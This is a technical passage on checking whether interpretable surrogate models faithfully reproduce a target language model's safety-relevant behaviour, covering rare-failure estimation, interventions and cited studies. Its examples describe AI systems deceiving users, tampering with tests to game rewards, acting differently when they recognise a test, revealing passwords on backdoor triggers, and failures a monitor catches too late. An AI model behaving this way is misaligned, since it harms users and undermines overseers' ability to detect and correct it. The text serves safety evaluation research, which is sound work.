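ALE gets the slope without measuring a second failure rate. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing rollouts, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average rate at which the sampled failures' log probabilities change with amplification. ALE can calculate this from both models' token probabilities alone. It sets how far to amplify using a scan based on KL divergence, which needs no labels.

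Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Each batch had 1,024 labelled rollouts. On short pieces of code with only one kind of failure, importance sampling with a labelled pilot was more accurate than ALE but needed about four times as many labels. On longer functions that could fail in several ways, ALE avoided importance sampling's largest errors, though its estimates still ranged from 0.12 to 5 times the direct count. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code. The developers of logit-path extrapolation contributed to the early stages of the work, so the results aren't fully independent support for that method.

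A threefold error may be acceptable for deciding whether a behaviour's rate is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, but it is too large for comparing similar models. If one estimate is three times too high and the other three times too low, their ratio is wrong by a factor of nine.

### Treating the target and surrogate alike

None of these experiments tested an interpretable surrogate. A method designed around the target could easily underestimate one model's failure rate more than the other's. Suppose both models fail once in 10,000 rollouts, but a proposal built by steering the target covers 90% of the target's failures and only 30% of the surrogate's. The estimates would tend to be 0.9 and 0.3 in 10,000, and the surrogate would wrongly look three times safer.

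A fairer proposal draws half its rollouts from a steered target and half from a steered surrogate. The evaluator scores every rollout under both the steered and unsteered versions of each model, and computes the weights using the average of the two steered models' probabilities. The same judged rollouts then provide estimates for both models. This requires the models to share a tokenizer and to assign probabilities from the prefix alone. The proposal still misses any failure that neither steered model produces.

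Extrapolation needs a separate check for each model, because the log failure rate may follow a straight line for the target and a curve for the surrogate. An unsafe variant made from the target is also likely to fail in the same ways as the target, so it may not reveal failures that only the surrogate has. Forecasts from elicited cases need the same test prompts and the same definition of the behaviour for both models.

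To check whether the method that needs fewer rollouts is equally accurate for both models, the evaluator can test it on a behaviour common enough to count directly. If the behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 rollouts, 30,000 rollouts from each model give about 30 cases. If the method estimates the target's rate correctly but gives only half the surrogate's actual rate, it isn't a fair basis for comparing the two on rarer behaviour. Passing this check is only limited support for the method, because rarer failures may take other forms.

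## Which behaviours must match for a safety claim

A surrogate can score well on every measure described so far and still lead to the wrong answer to a safety question. The evaluator therefore has to identify which behaviour of the target the safety claim depends on and test whether the surrogate reproduces it.

### Four kinds of claim

Researchers use surrogates to support four main kinds of claim about a target, and each needs a different kind of match.

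| Claim about the target | What must match |
|---|---|
| This mechanism produces behaviour X | The conditions that trigger X |
| The target has no mechanism for X | The rate of X under every condition where the target might show it |
| Changing this component will change X | The response of X to the same intervention |
| This internal signal will warn of X | The timing of X and of the signal within the rollout |

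Suppose researchers find units in a surrogate that respond to the word "urgent" and make it reveal a password. The surrogate and the target both reveal passwords in 10% of rollouts, but the target does so when users claim to be administrators. The explanation is then wrong for the target even though the rates match. It would be supported only if "urgent" in the prompt also made the target reveal passwords more often, by about as much as it does in the surrogate.

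A claim that the target has no mechanism for a behaviour X places the strictest requirements on a surrogate. If the target shows X under some condition and the surrogate never does, researchers can't expect to find the mechanism by studying the surrogate. If neither model shows X in the tests, the surrogate could still lack a mechanism that the target has, because the prompts may not have triggered X. A more informative check is to train a copy of the target to show X, build a surrogate of that copy by the usual method, and test whether the new surrogate also shows X. If it doesn't, finding no trace of X in the original surrogate is weak evidence that the target has no mechanism for it.

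For a claim about the effect of changing a component, the evaluator compares how much the behaviour changes in each model rather than how often it occurs. Suppose removing a component cuts the target's rate of revealing passwords from 10% to 2%. A surrogate whose rate falls from 13% to 5% reproduces the 8-point drop, although its rates are too high. A surrogate whose rate stays at 10% matches the target before the removal but doesn't reproduce the drop.

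A warning signal has to come early enough for a monitor to act on it. If the signal appears at token 40 and the surrogate reveals a password at token 60, the monitor has 20 tokens in which to stop it. But if the target reveals the password at token 30, the same signal comes too late. The evaluator should measure the delay between the signal and the failure on the target's own rollouts, and count how often the signal appears when nothing goes wrong.

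Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show how easily a claim can go beyond its evidence. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, they contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, that is evidence of the change's effect on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals). A claim about what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt needs even stronger evidence and applies only to that prompt.

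### Single answers and long rollouts

The length of the test depends on the behaviour. Some behaviours show up in one answer, while others appear only over a conversation or a series of actions.

| Behaviour | What to vary | Visible in a single answer | Visible only in longer rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Type and wording of the request | Whether the model refuses | Whether it gives in after repeated requests |
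| Deception | Whether misleading the user would help the model reach its goal | A false statement that appears only when it would help | Whether the model keeps to the story under questioning |
| Sycophancy (siding with a user who is wrong) | The opinion the user states | Whether the answer shifts towards that opinion | Whether the model drops a right answer after the user objects |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | Difficulty of the task, weakness of the scoring | Code that works only on the visible tests | Tampering with the tests after honest attempts fail |
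| Evaluation awareness (recognising a test) | Signs that the prompt is a test | Whether the model mentions a test | Whether it acts differently over the whole task |
| Unauthorised tool actions | Permissions and obstacles | One forbidden command | Several harmless-looking steps that lead to forbidden access |

Refusal is the easiest of these to compare because a model often refuses within the first few tokens. Deception is harder because a false statement may just be a mistake. The target's false statements look deceptive if it makes them more often when they would help it. A surrogate that makes the same statements whether or not they would help has not reproduced that pattern, even though its words match.

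For evaluation awareness, the difference in behaviour between test-like prompts and realistic ones matters more than the overall rate. The target might take a forbidden shortcut on 2% of prompts that look like tests and 12% of prompts that look like real use. A surrogate that takes the shortcut on 7% of both has the same average on an even mix of prompts, but researchers can't use it to study why the target behaves differently in the two settings.

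A surrogate can easily fail to reproduce behaviours that take several steps. Suppose the target reaches forbidden files by taking five steps in order, and the surrogate is 20% less likely to take each one. The surrogate then completes the sequence only about a third as often as the target (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The evaluator would need to run both models in the same simulated computer system and compare their actions, because two models can describe their plans in similar words and then run different commands.

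A surrogate may also fail to reach the point where the behaviour starts. If the target tampers with tests after three failed attempts, a surrogate that gets stuck in a loop on the second attempt will never tamper with them. Starting both models from the target's transcript up to the third failure shows whether the surrogate has kept the behaviour.

### A surrogate that misses every triggered case

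A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the target reveals a password whenever the prompt contains a code phrase, and one prompt in 1,000 contains that phrase. The surrogate never reveals the password. On prompts without the phrase, it gives a rollout equivalent to the target's 99% of the time.

| Prompts | Number | Equivalent rollouts | Share |
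|---|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase | 9,990 | 9,890 | 99% |
| With the phrase | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,890 | 98.9% |

A surrogate that handled the phrase perfectly would score 99.0%. The 0.1-point gap is about one standard error for 10,000 prompts, so the overall score can't distinguish the two surrogates. A test with only 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of not including the phrase at all.

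The average hides the failure because it weights each condition by its share of the prompts. That share is a poor measure of the risk, since an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time.

The failure barely changes other averages either. Prompts with the phrase can add at most 0.001 to the average total variation. If the surrogate gives the target's reply to the phrase a probability of one in a million, the sequence KL rises by 13.8 nats on those prompts, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.014 nats.

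If the evaluator knows the phrase, they can test it separately. On 100 prompts that contain it, the surrogate would never match the model. The evaluator should report a score for each condition that matters to the claim and apply the tolerance to the worst one. They should also test phrases that resemble the trigger, because a surrogate that reveals the password after any unusual phrase hasn't reproduced the trigger either.

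An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase has to search for it in the target, because the surrogate has lost the behaviour. Direct sampling may need an impractical number of rollouts, as the earlier calculations for rare events show.

Ordinary samples can reveal little of what a model has learned. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents full of invented facts, for example about drug regulation or Roman concrete. They generated text from an empty prompt or a vague opening such as "The", and had a judge score how many of the invented facts appeared. For a model with 32 billion parameters, ordinary sampling scored 1.82 out of 5, where any score above 2 requires specific facts. The score rose to 4.36 when they amplified the difference between the model's token probabilities before and after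 fine-tuning and adjusted the settings.

A surrogate that had lost these facts might have looked much like its target in ordinary samples. The amplified text also mentioned Dr Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert nobody had meant to implant. The model that wrote the training documents had included her in all five topics. Amplification can therefore reveal behaviour that the evaluator didn't think to test for. However, the invented facts had no trigger, and behaviour that depends on an exact phrase could be harder to find.

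### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate can also fail on a whole class of inputs that its usual tests leave out. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by simplifying small transformers and comparing the simplified versions with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

In the first experiment, two-layer models learned to complete strings of brackets such as "([]{})". The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does mainly in its second attention layer. Friedman and colleagues simplified that layer in three ways:

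- They kept only the few directions along which the layer's internal vectors varied most.
- They replaced each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors.
- They moved all the attention to the single position with the highest score.

They fitted the first two simplifications to 1,000 training strings. The third needed no data.

The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Replacing vectors with typical ones had a similar effect. Both simplifications made the original look worse at handling new inputs than it was.

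Moving all the attention to one position caused the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original on familiar and new patterns, but not on strings with deeper nesting. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model was right slightly more often. A surrogate can therefore match its target on one kind of unfamiliar input but not another.

If a surrogate fails at a dangerous task in a new setting, safety researchers might wrongly conclude that the target would fail too. If the surrogate keeps refusing in a new setting, they might wrongly trust the target to keep refusing there as well.

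Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often in the unfamiliar languages than in Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which depend on exact positions in the text. Simplifying one head, which seemed to copy earlier text, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language. Agreement was not clearly lower for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

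One possible explanation is that simplification keeps the features that account for most of the variation in ordinary data. A feature that hardly varies there may still be essential on unusual inputs. Fitting the surrogate to more varied data might close some of these gaps, but the evaluator must then test it on unusual inputs that were not in that data.

In these experiments, Friedman and colleagues used small models and changed only one part of each model at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences. They also scored single predictions on fixed text. In a rollout, a surrogate's own errors can lead it to unfamiliar text even when the prompt is ordinary.

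### The same answer for different reasons

Two models can also give the same answer because of different parts of the input. Suppose both output "yes" to a question about a two-sentence passage. Deleting the first sentence changes the first model's answer, and deleting the second sentence changes the second model's. Someone who used the first model to explain the second would point to the wrong sentence.

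*Surrogate Fidelity* measures how often this happens. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They computed two scores for each pair of models:

1. Prediction fidelity compares how strongly the models favour "yes" over "no", measured by the difference between the two logits.
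2. Attribution fidelity compares how much that difference changes when the researchers delete one sentence from the prompt.

Both scores are squared correlations, so a score of 1 means one model's values predict the other's perfectly after rescaling. The test used 3,270 prompts and about 27,500 deletions.

| Prompts and deletions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
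| Sample of prompts, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes" questions that both models get right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "No" questions that both models get right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

These figures are medians over pairs of models. Across seven sets of tests, prediction fidelity was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons. Noise doesn't explain the low attribution scores, since repeated measurements gave a score of at least 0.913.

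Capable models mostly favour the correct answer to a yes/no question, and this alone makes their predictions correlate. In the lower rows of the table, most of the gap disappears among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses when both models are right. Chlenski and colleagues treat the reversal as a diagnostic, because selecting questions that both models get right also narrows the range of predictions. The results still show that agreement on answers can overstate agreement on reasons, partly because two competent models will agree on easy questions.

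Similar internal patterns can also mislead an evaluator. The open models' attention patterns agreed closely, with a median score of 0.904, but gave almost no information about which sentences affected another model's answer (0.002). The evaluator can't assume that an internal measure is relevant to the claimed behaviour just because two models agree on it.

Averages also hid large differences between prompts. When Qwen 2.5-14B stood in for GPT-4o, it identified the most influential sentence 82% of the time on the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, but only 47% of the time on the rest. A simple rule based on shared words was right 63% of the time on that first third. A surrogate can therefore be good enough for some prompts in a benchmark but not for others.

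None of these models was trained to copy another, so a surrogate trained on its target's outputs or activations could do better. The experiments covered only questions with a fixed set of answers. For rollouts, researchers would need to delete part of the prompt, have both models generate new responses, and compare how each model's behaviour changed.

### Why matching behaviour doesn't show a matching mechanism

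Even perfect agreement in behaviour would not show that the surrogate and the model use the same mechanism. One program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both print 5,050, and both are right for any other range, so it is impossible to tell from their outputs which method each one uses.

*How far can observation take us* calls a simplified model observationally faithful if it gives the same output as the original for every input in a chosen range. The two programs meet this standard. It is demanding for a surrogate, but meeting it still doesn't identify the mechanism.

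Transcoders can compute a layer's output differently from the target model, even though they have to match it layer by layer. This matching might make them seem safer. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpretability, compares it to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. But the article also reports that transcoders do compute outputs differently, with an example involving absolute values and repeated data. A transcoder could, for instance, use one unit to memorise the answer for an input it sees very often, even though the original layer calculates that answer like any other.

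Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, since a unit can contribute to the output of several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical model with a known mechanism. The original model reached its answer through several sequential steps, but the transcoder could match its behaviour while replacing those steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

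A surrogate may reproduce the target's behaviour through different internal steps, and that difference could matter a lot for safety. Suppose the target first detects whether it is in a test, and the result determines whether it follows a rule. A surrogate could link features of the prompt directly to following or breaking the rule. Researchers examining the surrogate would then find no step that detects a test, although the target has one.

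Barez and colleagues, who raised the same worry about deception circuits, would like a theory that bounds how much two models' computations can differ at a given reconstruction error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points to a related gap in using transcoder weights to explain a model. The weights describe the model only as well as the transcoder approximates it, and the method doesn't include the size of that error in the explanation.

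*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) also relies on token agreement to support a claim of absence. It traces circuits in replacement models of four sizes and reports no "extractive" circuits in the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It rules out a poor replacement as the reason because that replacement matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time, in a test with 50 prompts for each stage of the task. The close match makes a badly broken replacement unlikely. But the replacement could have produced the same tokens through a different computation, so the original might still have an extractive circuit.

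Researchers often leave this step in the argument unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed. Many reported a validation score as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score would support it. A second audit, of 30 papers, had similar results, although the exact counts depended on how the two reviewers applied the rules.

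### What disagreement and interventions can settle

Comparing behaviour is still useful because a mismatch can rule out a claim. If the target always reveals the password after the code phrase and the surrogate never does, researchers can't use the surrogate to argue that the target lacks this behaviour. They can reject that argument without knowing either model's mechanism.

Testing a surrogate on unusual inputs rules out more claims than testing it on ordinary ones. In *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, an online discussion of the cross-layer result, one reader suggests defining a faithful surrogate as one that still matches the model on unfamiliar data. The reply is that a faithful surrogate should pass this test, but passing doesn't prove it is faithful, because two models could both multiply any numbers perfectly using different methods.

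Intervening on models' internals can reveal differences between them that no input could. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same, so only a magnet can distinguish them. For the surrogate with shortcuts, changing the target's internal step for detecting a test would change whether the target follows the rule. The surrogate has no such step to change, so comparing the two would reveal the mismatch.

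Barez and colleagues recommend interchange interventions, which work like this:

1. Run the target on two prompts, such as one from an administrator and one from an ordinary user.
2. Copy the internal values that supposedly represent "administrator" from the first run into the second.
3. Let the target continue, and record whether it now reveals the password.
4. Make the corresponding change in the surrogate and compare the results.

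If the surrogate switches to revealing the password and the target doesn't, those values play different roles in the two models. Researchers can also train a surrogate to pass such tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related technique, Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder when small changes to the input affect its output differently from how they affect the original layer's. This makes it harder for the transcoder to copy the layer's output by another method, but a match on small changes doesn't show that the transcoder and the layer would respond alike to large ones.

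The hesitation experiment in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* shows how much interventions can add over long rollouts. Hu, Ward and colleagues found one group of units in the surrogate that promotes words such as "wait" and another that responds to fixed positions in the chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message and the model's reply begin. Removing both groups cut the surrogate's use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. They then added the units to the hybrid model, which hardly ever hesitates.

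| Units added to the hybrid | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Formatting units only | 0.2 |
| Word-promoting units only | 1.5 |
| Both | 8.2 |

The two groups clearly work together, and changing 50,000 random units had a smaller effect than changing these 5,623. This is good evidence about the surrogate's mechanism, but the evidence about the target is weaker. The researchers could make the same change in the target only at half strength, so the shorter answers support a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size.

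Evaluators can also check whether their tests can detect a wrong mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to build models that do the same task by known, different mechanisms. The method uses training to find several explicit programs for the task, checks that the programs differ, and then trains networks to follow each one internally. If a set of interventions can't distinguish these networks, passing the same interventions is weak evidence that a surrogate shares its target's mechanism.

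### Explaining a single output

Some explanations cover only one output, such as why the target revealed a password in a particular conversation. Researchers can test these without having the surrogate write whole rollouts, by running it on the target's own text and studying the token where the password begins. This method, called teacher forcing, keeps the surrogate's errors from building up across tokens.

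A local surrogate needs to match the model only within a stated neighbourhood of one input. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the researchers defined that neighbourhood and what share of test cases had an acceptable fit. For a language model, the neighbourhood might be a conversation and slightly reworded versions of it.

Small changes in wording matter because an explanation that fits only one wording is weak evidence of what caused the output. In an example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), a safety auditor reads the most active features of a transcoder or sparse autoencoder and blocks a request about growing a pathogen culture. After a slight rewording, the most active features relate to workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

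Ladner and Althoff tested surrogates for five families of open models by replacing words with synonyms or having another model rephrase the sentence. In the transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing one word to a synonym could displace about a quarter of the 20 most active features, averaged across layers, and rephrasing the sentence could displace about half. Some of this change may come from the target models themselves, since one of them changed its next token after 21% of the single-synonym edits. The evaluator should therefore make the same edits to the target's input and check whether the surrogate's features change when the target's behaviour does not.

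An explanation of one token may also miss the decision that mattered. If the target starts a lie at token 20 and repeats it at token 400, studying token 400 might show only that the target was staying consistent with its earlier text. Researchers can study both positions on the target's rollout, again without having the surrogate write anything.

Claims about what would have happened otherwise require rollouts. To show that removing a component would have stopped the target from lying, researchers have to remove it and let a model continue from there. The target should generate the continuation if researchers can intervene in it. If they can only intervene in the surrogate, its rollouts have to match the target's both before and after the change.
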